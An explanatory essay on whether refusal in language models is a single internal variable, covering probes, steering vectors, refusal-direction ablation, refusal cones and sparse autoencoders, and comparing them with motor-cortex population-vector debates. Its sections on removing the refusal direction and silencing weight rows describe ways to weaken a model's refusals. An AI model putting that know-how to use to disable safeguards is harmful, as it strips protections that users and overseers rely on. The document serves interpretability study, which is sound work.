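# Is refusal one variable inside a language model? What probes and steering vectors show, judged by neuroscience

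## Probes, steering vectors and the question of one variable

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that build chat assistants on these models train them to refuse some requests. Researchers often use two tools to study what happens inside the network when it refuses. A linear probe reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the network's internal numbers. A steering vector changes those numbers while the network runs, to change what it writes. Each tool works with a single direction in a space of many dimensions, so it is natural to speak of refusal as one quantity that can be high or low.

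An assistant may refuse requests for different reasons, perhaps in nearly the same words. It may decline to give instructions for building a bomb because they are dangerous, to say whether to double a dose of heart medicine because it lacks a doctor's standing, or to count the coins in a jar because it has no picture of the jar. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these kinds of refusal and adds others, including refusals of requests that are beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a person, and harmless requests that it turns down by mistake. Refusals also vary in wording, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, separates explicit ones from those that the reader has to infer.

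Does one internal quantity rise in all three cases and lead to the refusal, or do several internal states produce the same sentence? Neuroscientists have long asked this kind of question about brains, and some of their distinctions also apply to language models.

### Reading an activation and changing it

A language model is a stack of layers. As *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the network first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then reads from that list, computes something, and adds its result back in. The running sum, which is the original list plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the list at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and researchers treat it as a point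 in a space with that many dimensions.

All layers pass information through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own, so it is a sensible place to look for what earlier layers have computed about a request. The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no special reason for a single coordinate, such as the 512th, to mean anything, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts along such directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, treats this hypothesis as the idea behind steering vectors and suggests that they may fail because it does not always hold.

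A linear probe scores the activation *h* with a weighted sum, *w·h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …, where *w* contains one weight per coordinate. A researcher fits the weights to labelled examples and sets a threshold. The probe classifies an activation as "refusal" if its score is above the threshold and "no refusal" if it is below. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *a·v*, where *v* is the steering vector and the number *a* sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the mean difference, which is the average activation for one class of texts minus the average for another. If the first class contains requests that a model should refuse and the second contains requests it should answer, the mean difference is the refusal direction, the subject of the next section.

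An example with two coordinates shows both operations. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. The mean difference is (2, 0), so only the first coordinate seems to matter. But suppose something irrelevant, such as the length of the request, also shifts both coordinates by the same amount. A good probe then has the weights *w* = (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels the shared shift. The average refused request scores 2 and the average answered request scores 0, so the threshold can sit at 1. A long request with *h* = (3, 3) has the same first coordinate as the average refused request, but its score is 3 − 3 = 0, and the probe correctly classifies it as answered. Steering by adding the mean difference once changes this activation to (5, 3) and raises its score to 2.

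The second coordinate has a large weight although it carries no information about refusal. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a similar case with two voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. A voxel that contains only noise can get a substantial negative weight because it cancels the noise in its neighbour. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to where a property is represented, and the direction that best predicts the property need not be the one along which the classes differ.

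The example also shows why the two tools can seem to confirm each other. Steering along *v* changes the score of every probe that is not at right angles to *v*, because *w*·(*h* + *a·v*) = *w·h* + *a*(*w·v*). This follows from arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the probe and vector have found the same variable. Adding (0, −2) to the activation (3, 3) would also have raised the score from 0 to 2, although (0, −2) is at right angles to the mean difference. If the rest of the network depended only on this score, the two vectors would have the same effect on behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a behavioural effect alone does not justify claiming that a vector represents a concept.

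### Three measures for later use

The cosine similarity of two directions is their weighted sum *w·v* divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For the probe (1, −1) and the mean difference (2, 0), it is about 0.71. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0. Two refusal directions with a similarity of 0.5 would therefore be much closer than chance would explain, but still far from identical.

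AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe separates two classes without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three refused requests score 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and two answered ones score 1 and 0, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. The result depends heavily on which examples are tested. A probe that separates bomb requests from cake recipes with an AUROC of 1 may still do no better than chance on questions about coins in a jar.

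A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds directions without labels by learning to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes **f** = σ(W_enc **x** + b_enc) from the activation **x**, where σ is a nonlinear function and training keeps most entries of **f** at or near zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as W_dec **f** + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction, called a "feature" here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, traces the approach to early proposals in neuroscience that brains represent information with sparse, interpretable basic signals. A learned direction may not match anything the model itself uses, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*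 (2026) treats the directions only as candidates.

### Populations of neurons, encoding and decoding

The brain's counterpart to an activation is the activity of a neural population, a group of neurons considered together. A neuroscientist counts how often each recorded neuron fires in a short window and gets a list of numbers. For example, *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of 27,380 neurons from 225 mouse brain regions, counted in 20-millisecond windows. Such counts are noisy and cover only a small sample of the brain's neurons, whereas a researcher with access to a language model can record every coordinate of an activation exactly. In a population code, neurons carry information jointly, and no single neuron is enough to recover it. Many neurons also have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of variables.

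A decoding model predicts a variable from neural activity. An encoding model goes the other way and predicts the activity from the variable. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that nearly all probes of artificial networks had been decoders. (The encoder and decoder inside a sparse autoencoder are something else; *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns about this clash of terms.)

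The choice of direction matters because the two models answer different questions. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, explain this with a person who looks at apples and decides which to eat. Let *s* be the ripeness of the apple and *r* the neural response. The mutual information I(*s*;*r*) is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the entropy H measures how much a variable varies in the first place. Then

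sensitivity = I(*s*;*r*) / H(*s*)  and  specificity = I(*s*;*r*) / H(*r*).

Sensitivity is the share of the variation in ripeness that can be recovered from the response, and a decoding model's accuracy approximates it. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that ripeness explains, and the relevant model for it is the encoding model. Suppose a response takes four values equally often, two only for ripe apples and two only for unripe ones. Ripeness varies by one bit and the response by two, so sensitivity is 1 and specificity is one half. The gap is likely to be much larger in a language model. An activation with thousands of coordinates reflects topic, grammar, language and much else, so a probe could decode refusal from it perfectly even if refusal explained only a tiny part of the activation's variation.

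### What "one represented variable" requires

The claim that a model represents refusal as one variable has three parts, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

The first is coverage, which means that the same quantity varies across all cases of refusal. It must be higher for the bomb, the heart medicine and the jar of coins than for similar requests that the model answers. A quantity that tracked danger would fail this test because it would be higher for the bomb but not for the coins.

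The quantity must also have a stable form, meaning that it keeps its direction, and roughly its threshold, when other things change, such as the language of the request, its length or its place in a conversation. A model might represent refusal along one direction in English and another in French. Someone who knew which language the request was in could still read the quantity, but a probe fitted on English would fail on French.

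The last condition is use. Later layers must take the quantity as an input when they produce the answer.

A probe can test coverage and stable form only within the range of its test examples. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that tells one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. Because any two pictures produce different signals in the retina, the decoder would work there, even though the retina doesn't represent the category "cat" in a simple form. Testing whether a decoder detects the category requires pictures of other cats and dogs. The equivalent test for refusal, called cross-condition generalisation, is to fit the probe on requests about bombs and test it on requests about coins, or to fit it in one language and test it in another. The examples also have to separate features that usually occur together. In the apple experiment of Pohl and colleagues, a response to colour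 looks like a response to ripeness if all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones are not. Similarly, a probe that detects weapons vocabulary looks like a refusal probe unless the test includes questions about the history of the bomb.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 argument by Elazar and colleagues that probe accuracy shows a property can be extracted from a model, but is no evidence for or against the model using it. Finding the information before an action doesn't show that it helps produce the action either. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) notes that information about a movement can reach the brain's touch area before the movement starts, because the motor area sends a copy of its command there. An intermediate layer of a language model could similarly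 hold a copy of a decision that other components carry out. The usual argument for linear probes is that a single downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum. That makes the information usable, but *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes usable information from information that is actually used.

Steering tests whether the model uses the information, because it intervenes on the activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts a successful probe as proof that the information is present and exploitable, and a suitable change in behaviour after an intervention as proof that the state plays a role in the mechanism. The second inference seems slightly too generous when the intervention only adds a vector *v*. A change in behaviour then shows that later layers respond to the addition, but not that the model moves its own activations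 along *v* when it refuses without steering. Adding a large vector may also disturb much else, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare vectors at an equal side effect, measured by how far each one shifts the model's predictions on neutral text.

Removing the direction comes closer to testing the condition. For a direction *r* of length 1, researchers replace *h* with *h* − (*h·r*)*r*, which sets the component along *r* to zero, and check whether refusals stop. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines information as used only if removing it lowers performance on the task. Even when a quantity passes this test, what it represents can remain unclear. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and mediates the snap at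 prey. Researchers have known its role for decades but still debate exactly what its activity represents.

None of these tests can rule out several variables when applied to a mixture of refusals. For example, a layer could have three coordinates, with the bomb request at (1, 0, 0), the medical question at (0, 1, 0), the coins at (0, 0, 1) and every answered request at (0, 0, 0). A later layer adds the three numbers, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds one half. A probe fitted on all the requests together can have the weights (1, 1, 1), and its AUROC is 1. The mean difference points the same way, and adding enough of it to any answered request produces a refusal. Removing that direction turns the bomb activation into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), whose sum is zero, and stops the other two refusals too. Yet this layer holds three separate quantities, which show up only when a researcher fits a direction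 on one kind of refusal and tests it on the others. The direction from the bomb requests, (1, 0, 0), gives the coins a score of 0, and removing it leaves the refusal about the coins intact. Steering with it would still make the model refuse any request, because refusal depends only on the sum. At the later layer refusal is one quantity, so the number of variables can change from one layer of a network to the next.

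## One direction that makes a model refuse

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made the refusal direction a standard object of study. The paper covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Arditi and colleagues ran a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones through each model and recorded the activations at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens follow the user's text and mark where the reply begins, so by then the model has processed the whole request but has written nothing. The difference between the two sets' mean activations gives one vector for each layer and token, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 vectors. They tested the vectors on new instructions and kept the one for each model that best controlled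 refusal without much effect on ordinary answers.

They then added this vector to the activations while the models processed harmless instructions, and the models refused. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Removing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests much less often.

These results made it reasonable to think that refusal was a single variable. The vector came from averages over many topics, yet it worked on individual requests that had little in common. A researcher could turn refusal up with one number, the strength *a*. The same method worked in all 13 models, although several companies had trained them on different data. Still, a single vector can work even if refusal depends on several separate quantities, although one might expect it to miss some of them. The three-coordinate layer at the end of the previous section holds three quantities, yet one vector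 makes the model refuse anything.

Of the three conditions for a single variable, the experiment mostly supports use. Its evidence for coverage is weak because all the refused requests used to compute the average were harmful. It has no bearing on the jar of coins, and Joad and colleagues later found different directions for different kinds of refusal, which a later section compares. The choice of examples also leaves the vector's meaning unclear, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their content as well as in the model's response. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found separate features for harm and for refusal. Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what their directions represent and described the work as an existence proof, so other directions may work just as well.

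### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal. They started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, which changes a vector in small steps towards a stated goal, rather than subtracting averages. The goal was a vector that made the probability of a refusal rise steadily as more of it was added, with little effect on anything else. In most of the seven models they used, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the new vectors made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more reliably than the mean difference did.

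They then extended the search from single vectors to whole regions. Take *N* vectors *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The cone that they span contains every combination

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero.

The definition leaves out negative weights because they would push against refusal, so two vectors span a quarter of a plane and three span a region shaped like the corner of a room. During the search, Wollschläger and colleagues tested random mixtures as well as the edges *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, so the directions in between had to work too. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became weaker, and this happened sooner in small models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models can fit more distinct directions,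 since an activation has 5,120 coordinates in their largest Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest.

So the refusal direction is not unique, but refusal may still depend on one variable rather than five. Suppose it depends on a single weighted sum, *w·h*. Adding any vector with a positive component along *w* raises that sum. Five vectors at right angles to each other can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *w*, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights has at least that much. These mixtures form a five-dimensional cone of vectors that all induce refusal by raising the same sum.

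This account also predicts part of what Wollschläger and colleagues saw. The best direction would lie in the middle of the cone and the weakest at the edges, where similarity to *w* would be at most 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.58 in three and 0.5 in four. In their searches, the edges did tend to fail first, and the weakest directions got worse with each added dimension. Other accounts could predict the same decline, so we can't tell from the cone alone whether refusal is one variable or several.

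### Right angles and independence

When two vectors are at right angles, removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged in that activation. But the removal can still change that component in later layers, because the next layer computes its output from the whole activation and adds it back.

Suppose an activation is (2, 0), and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, which gives (2, 2). If a researcher holds the first coordinate at zero, the second doesn't change at first. But the next layer then adds zero to the second and gives (0, 0), so the intervention on the first coordinate has also changed the final value of the second from 2 to 0.

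Wollschläger and colleagues found this happening in real models. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the mean difference and followed both through the layers on 128 harmful instructions, measuring the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation at the last token. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer *l* under study,

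cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾ without μ, λ)  and  cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾ without λ, μ).

Here "*x*⁽ˡ⁾ without μ" is the activation when the researcher removes μ at each layer along the way. The condition requires that removing one direction does not change how strongly the other appears, either directly or through later computation. The toy example fails this test even though its axes are at right angles.

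To find such pairs, Wollschläger and colleagues penalized any difference between the two sides of these equations during their search. They found several directions that were nearly independent of the mean difference and of one another, and that still influenced refusal far more than random vectors did. Each additional direction tended to have less influence than the last. Intervening on several together had a larger effect than intervening on one, but combining mean differences from several layers did not increase the effect.

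That last comparison is probably the best evidence here against a single variable, since extra copies of one quantity should add nothing. But Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed fully distinct mechanisms, because it used the same target responses for every direction, and they had produced those responses by intervening along the mean difference. The criterion also concerns how strongly a direction appears in the activations, so two directions can pass it and still contribute to the same sum later in the model. In the three-coordinate layer, for example, the quantity for the bomb doesn't affect the quantity for the coins, but the next layer adds them.

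It also matters whether the model uses these directions when nobody intervenes on its activations. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adding text to a prompt can shift the activations along one of them, so the model's ordinary processing can produce such a shift. But they had to optimise the text for this purpose, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary requests move the activations along each direction separately.

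### Many contributors to one direction

The residual stream is a running total, so researchers can trace its component along the refusal direction to the parts of the network that supplied it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) does this for four open models. Each layer adds two outputs to the stream, one from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and one from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The stream at the input of layer *l*, counting layers from zero, is therefore the sum of 2*l* + 1 contributions, two from each earlier layer and one from the token's original list of numbers.

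The mean difference splits in the same way. If *r*ᶜ is the mean difference in the output of component *c*, the component's share of the total direction *r* is

share of *c* = (*r*ᶜ·*r*) / (*r·r*),

and the shares of all the components add up to 1. To see which of them matter for steering, Siu and colleagues intervened on the outputs of selected components instead of on the running total, and dropped components one at a time until the effect began to suffer. Between 28 and 48 per cent of the components were enough to reproduce most of the effect of steering the whole stream. In two of the models the components left out had almost no effect by themselves. In the other two they had a weaker effect of their own, which suggests some redundancy.

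The selected components supplied only 50 to 63 per cent of the direction. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions, and the MLPs' contributions were smaller and more spread out. In Qwen3-4B, two MLPs produced outputs that pointed against the refusal direction. The components' outputs also had their largest entries at different coordinates. Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is not spread diffusely through the network. That seems fair, but the single number a probe would measure at the chosen layer is the sum of many different contributions.

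They also argue that the direction lines up with particular coordinates of the stream, because steering still works with only about half of them. This seems doubtful, because the refusal direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one. The 51 to 54 per cent of coordinates they keep hold 95 per cent of its squared length, and a random direction needs about 55 per cent to reach the same share. Their control is also flawed, because rotating the direction at random before keeping its largest coordinates produces a random direction, which would be unlikely to steer refusal even with all its coordinates.

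Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, worked at a finer scale, on single rows of the weight matrices. Each row produces one output number, so setting the row to zero silences that output. They looked for rows that favour compliant openings such as "Sure" over refusing ones such as "Unfortunately", and do so more strongly for harmful requests than for matching benign ones. Silencing the highest-scoring rows should make the model refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised refusals of requests about hate and crime from at most 49 per cent to between 82 and 95 per cent, while refusals of the matching benign requests stayed at 8 per cent or below.

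They ranked the rows with two established methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit for an output backwards through the network, and integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity as the inputs gradually change. Both rankings led to refusal, but their top 1 per cent of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent (rows on both lists as a share of rows on either), compared with about 0.5 per cent by chance. This held in all four models and for every type of harmful request they tested.

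Which rows are silenced matters, even though two nearly separate lists both work. Eswar and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by silencing the same number of rows in each layer, but choosing them at random. For requests about hate, refusals averaged 27 per cent after silencing random rows and 81 per cent after silencing the selected ones. For medical requests the figures were 0.3 and 77 per cent, although silencing that many rows also badly damaged the model's general abilities.

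Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as lying in a redundant subspace. Their result fits that description but doesn't require it. They silenced rows that favour compliance, so the experiment shows that compliance can be disrupted in many ways, which could be true even if refusal weren't stored in many places. The induced refusals were also less selective than the figures for benign requests suggest. On a harder test that used harmless requests resembling harmful ones, refusals rose from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent.

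### A direction for the opening word

Refusals caused by a lack of knowledge show more clearly what a steering vector may be acting on. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B questions that it often could not answer, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model gave wrong answers more often than it refused, and its refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Before the model wrote anything, a linear probe predicted whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. Kazei then passed the probe's direction through the part of the model that turns activations into scores for the next token. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of the word "as".

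A sparse autoencoder split the direction into features for an apologetic tone, official language, politeness and other aspects of style. One of them, feature 2191, corresponded to the opening "As". Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added this feature's direction to the activation just before the reply. At sufficient strength, this made the next token a refusal opener in all 30 cases. The feature for an apologetic tone had been active in 97 per cent of refusals, but adding its direction at comparable strengths produced no apologies.

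At about twice the strength, the probe direction had the same effect as feature 2191, and so did a third direction that Kazei had optimised to produce refusal openers. The three directions were between 50 and 81 degrees apart. The results below are for the probe direction, with 30 questions in each group.

| Strength of the push, relative to the length of the activation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
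| Wrong answers: reply now opens like a refusal | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answers: reply becomes a full refusal | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Correct answers: reply now opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct answers: reply is still correct | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

The model can begin with "As of 2024" and still answer the question, which it did in most cases. Forcing it to begin with those words, without changing its activations, led to full refusals about as often as steering did, roughly one time in three.

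Kazei takes this match as a sign that the whole effect comes through the first token, but the experiment's design guarantees that result. Kazei applied the push only once, after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. No later layer could process it, so it could affect the rest of the reply only through the choice of the first token. The experiment can't show whether an earlier layer holds a more general quantity for "I don't know this", and Kazei leaves pushes at earlier layers to future work.

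Even so, three directions that look quite different all act on one variable, the choice of an opening word. Wollschläger and colleagues counted induced refusals by searching the replies for common refusal phrases. This method can count a reply that opens with a refusal phrase even if the model doesn't go on to refuse. The risk is probably smaller in their case because they steered at every token position, so the vector could also affect later words.

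### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

If three directions can act on one variable, counting the vectors that work is a poor way to count representations. In the most extreme example, which doesn't involve refusal, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) found more than 800 steering vectors, all at right angles to one another, that made a model respond with computer code. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as suggesting that a model may encode similar behaviours through multiple linearly independent representations.

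The way Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found the vectors makes this inference hard to accept. They used a small Qwen chat model whose activations have 2,048 coordinates, and began with one vector that made the model produce code when added at layer 8. They then searched for more vectors, each at right angles to all the previous ones, that would produce the same activations at layer 16 as the first. The search therefore selected for vectors whose differences disappear within eight layers. A nonlinear network can map many different inputs to nearly the same output, just as squaring maps both 3 and −3 to 9, so the 800 vectors may be different ways of reaching the same later state.

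Geometry limits how far the code vectors could all be acting on a single linear readout at layer 8, as the refusal cone might. For any set of vectors at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosine similarities with a fixed direction *d* add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors share this total equally, each has a similarity of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.022, positive or negative, so the code vectors would be aligned with *d* only slightly better than chance.

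Greater length could make up for some of this. The original vector had a length of 7 and the later ones about 20, and those that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened to 7 stopped working. But when they added the average of 20 vectors, the model wrote no code, even though that average pushes along *d* exactly as far as the individual vectors do on average, which should be enough if the readout is linear. Averages of code vectors did work after being rescaled to the length of the individual vectors. The length of the whole vector therefore seems to matter, not just its component along one direction. One possible reason is that these models rescale each activation before a layer reads it, so a long enough vector outweighs the rest of the activation.

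The model probably doesn't have 800 representations of code, but a single weighted sum at layer 8 doesn't explain the vectors either. As a better test, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest letting the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the 800 directions appear strongly in its activations. The same test would also work for the refusal cones and the independent directions. If they represent different variables, the unsteered model's activations should move along different ones for different requests.

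## Motor cortex: reading arm direction from neurons that may not encode it

The motor cortex is a strip of the brain's surface that drives voluntary movement, and damage to it can leave an arm almost completely paralysed. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have been able to use the activity of a few hundred of its neurons to calculate which way a monkey is moving its arm. They agree that these neurons help cause the movement, but have disagreed for decades about whether the neurons encode its direction.

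### The population vector

In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published an experiment with rhesus monkeys trained to hold down a central button and then push whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The buttons were 12.5 centimetres from the centre, in directions spread evenly through three-dimensional space. The researchers recorded single neurons during these movements and later pooled the recordings.

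Most of the neurons fired during movements in many directions, but fastest for one, the neuron's preferred direction. The firing rate *d* roughly followed a cosine:

*d* = *b* + *k* cos θ,

where *b* is the neuron's average rate, *k* is the depth of its tuning, and θ is the angle between the movement and the preferred direction. One neuron had a *b* of 17.4 impulses per second and a *k* of 17.3. Its fitted rate was therefore about 35 in the preferred direction, 17 at right angles to it and close to 0 in the opposite direction. Of 282 neurons, 224 fitted the formula well enough to pass a significance test. Another 41 had no reliable preference, and 17 varied with direction in some other way.

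One cosine-tuned neuron cannot identify a movement. A rate of 26 from the neuron above fits any movement at 60 degrees to its preferred direction, and those movements form a whole cone. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore combined the neurons. Each contributes an arrow along its preferred direction *C*ᵢ, and the arrow's length is the change in its firing rate from the average. The sum is the population vector:

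*P* = *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + …, where *w*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ.

If a neuron fires below its average rate, *w*ᵢ is negative and the arrow points the opposite way. With all 224 neurons, the angle between the population vector and the actual movement averaged 15.8 degrees. With 12 neurons picked at random from the same monkey, it was about 30 degrees.

The sum is easy to follow in a plane with four neurons, all with *k* = 1, and a movement at 30 degrees.

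| Preferred direction | Weight (cosine of the angle to the movement) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | (0.87, 0) |
| 90° | 0.50 | (0, 0.50) |
| 180° | −0.87 | (0.87, 0) |
| 270° | −0.50 | (0, 0.50) |

The contributions add up to (1.73, 1.00), which points to 30 degrees. If the electrode misses the fourth neuron, the sum is (1.73, 0.50), which points to about 16 degrees. The three remaining neurons fire as before, but two of them carry the horizontal part of the movement and only one carries the vertical part, so the vertical part counts half as much as it should.

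Recording more neurons in the same proportions would not help, because two hundred horizontal neurons and one hundred vertical ones still give 16 degrees. The error disappears for movements at exactly 0 or 90 degrees, so a researcher who tested only those directions would miss it. A decoder fitted to data would correct the imbalance by doubling the weight of the vertical neuron, although fitted weights also depend on noise that the neurons share.

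The population vector is similar to the mean difference used for steering. If all neurons are tuned equally deeply, its horizontal component weights each neuron in proportion to the difference between its average rates for rightward and leftward movements. Uneven sampling is less of a problem in a language model, where a researcher can record every coordinate of an activation. But the problem can return when a researcher measures a property by combining selected components. For example, if a sparse autoencoder had learned ten features for danger and one for missing knowledge, adding them up would give a "refusal" score that mostly measured danger.

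Two other results suggested that direction was more than a by-product. In a preliminary test with 88 neurons, the population vector also predicted movements from four new starting points in eight new directions. When the monkeys had to wait up to three seconds before moving, the vector pointed towards the coming movement while the arm was still at rest.

### A population vector for almost anything

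Sanger (1994) showed that a population vector appears under very general conditions. Part of the reason is that the analysis fits a cosine to every neuron, whatever its real response looks like. Suppose a neuron fires 8 impulses for one of eight evenly spaced directions in a plane and none for the other seven. The best-fitting curve is 1 + 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle from the direction that makes the neuron fire. This curve peaks at 3 instead of 8 and accounts for only 29 per cent of the variation, but it still gives the correct preferred direction. Sanger estimated that about 95 per cent of randomly generated tuning curves would pass the significance test for directional tuning. In one of the experiments Sanger discusses, about 84 per cent of neurons passed.

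Eight such narrow neurons, one for each direction, also produce a perfect population vector, because only the neuron for the current movement fires and the vector points in that neuron's direction. Georgopoulos and colleagues looked for sharply tuned neurons and saw none, so real motor cortex probably doesn't work like this. They learned this from the single neurons, not from the population vector, which would have been the same in either case.

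Sanger concludes that the vector follows mathematically from two facts: the neurons respond predictably to hand movement, and their preferred directions are spread roughly evenly. Both are real discoveries about motor cortex, but in this view the vector adds nothing to them. The same recordings could also yield vectors that predict joint angles or muscle lengths, because for a small movement, the displacement of the hand, the rotation of the joints and the change in muscle length are nearly linear functions of one another. If one weighted sum of firing rates gives the hand's displacement, other weighted sums will give the other two. Researchers therefore can't use decoding accuracy to determine which of the three the neurons encode, if they encode any.

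### Muscle commands that look like directions

In 2000 Emanuel Todorov worked out what recordings would look like if motor cortex neurons simply activated groups of muscles. This would be easy if a muscle's force depended only on how strongly the brain activated it. But an active muscle pulls less hard as it gets shorter, and less hard still while it is shortening quickly. To produce a given force, the cortex has to make up for both effects. Leaving out a correction for the geometry of the arm, the population vector at any moment should then equal

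force on outside objects + *m* × acceleration + *b* × velocity + *k* × position,

with the hand's movement measured about 100 milliseconds later. Todorov took approximate values from measurements of human arms: *m* = 1 kilogram, *b* = 10 newton-seconds per metre and *k* = 50 newtons per metre.

In one of his simulated reaches, speed peaked at 0.42 metres per second and acceleration at 1.85 metres per second squared, so the velocity term reached 4.2 newtons while the acceleration term stayed below 2. In a reach that starts from the centre, the position term points the same way as the velocity. The population vector therefore points along the movement, although no neuron in the model encodes direction.

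The model also predicts that the vector can point away from the direction of movement when the monkey pushes against a load, because the force term then contributes. Earlier experiments had found such distortions when monkeys moved the end of a pendulum. The vector sometimes reversed, and it reversed more often with a heavier pendulum. A pure signal for the direction of movement should not reverse or depend on the pendulum's weight.

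Georgopoulos and James Ashe had classified 290 single neurons by the variable that best predicted their firing. Target direction was the most common, at 47 per cent. Todorov generated 290 artificial neurons that responded to position, velocity and acceleration but not to direction, and put them through the same analysis. It classified 43 per cent of them as direction neurons. One reason is that the four variables resemble one another during a reach, so a mixture of position, velocity and acceleration can look more like direction than like any of those three.

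Todorov had partly blamed a mathematical transformation of the firing rates. Georgopoulos and Ashe replied that it made little difference, because without it they still classified 43 per cent of the neurons as direction neurons. Todorov answered that two versions of an analysis can agree and still share the same bias. When tested on artificial neurons, none of which were direction neurons, the analysis without the transformation still classified 26 per cent of them that way. Todorov's argument seems stronger. It shows that the method cannot establish that direction neurons exist, but not that there are none.

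Daniel Moran and Andrew Schwartz criticized the model because it treats a muscle as a spring even when the muscle is inactive, so a relaxed arm would float at chest height instead of hanging down. They also pointed out that the model fit their own data, from monkeys drawing spirals, only because of its position term. Todorov repeated the calculation with a much more detailed muscle model, which had 19 parameters taken from experiments, and got a similar fit.

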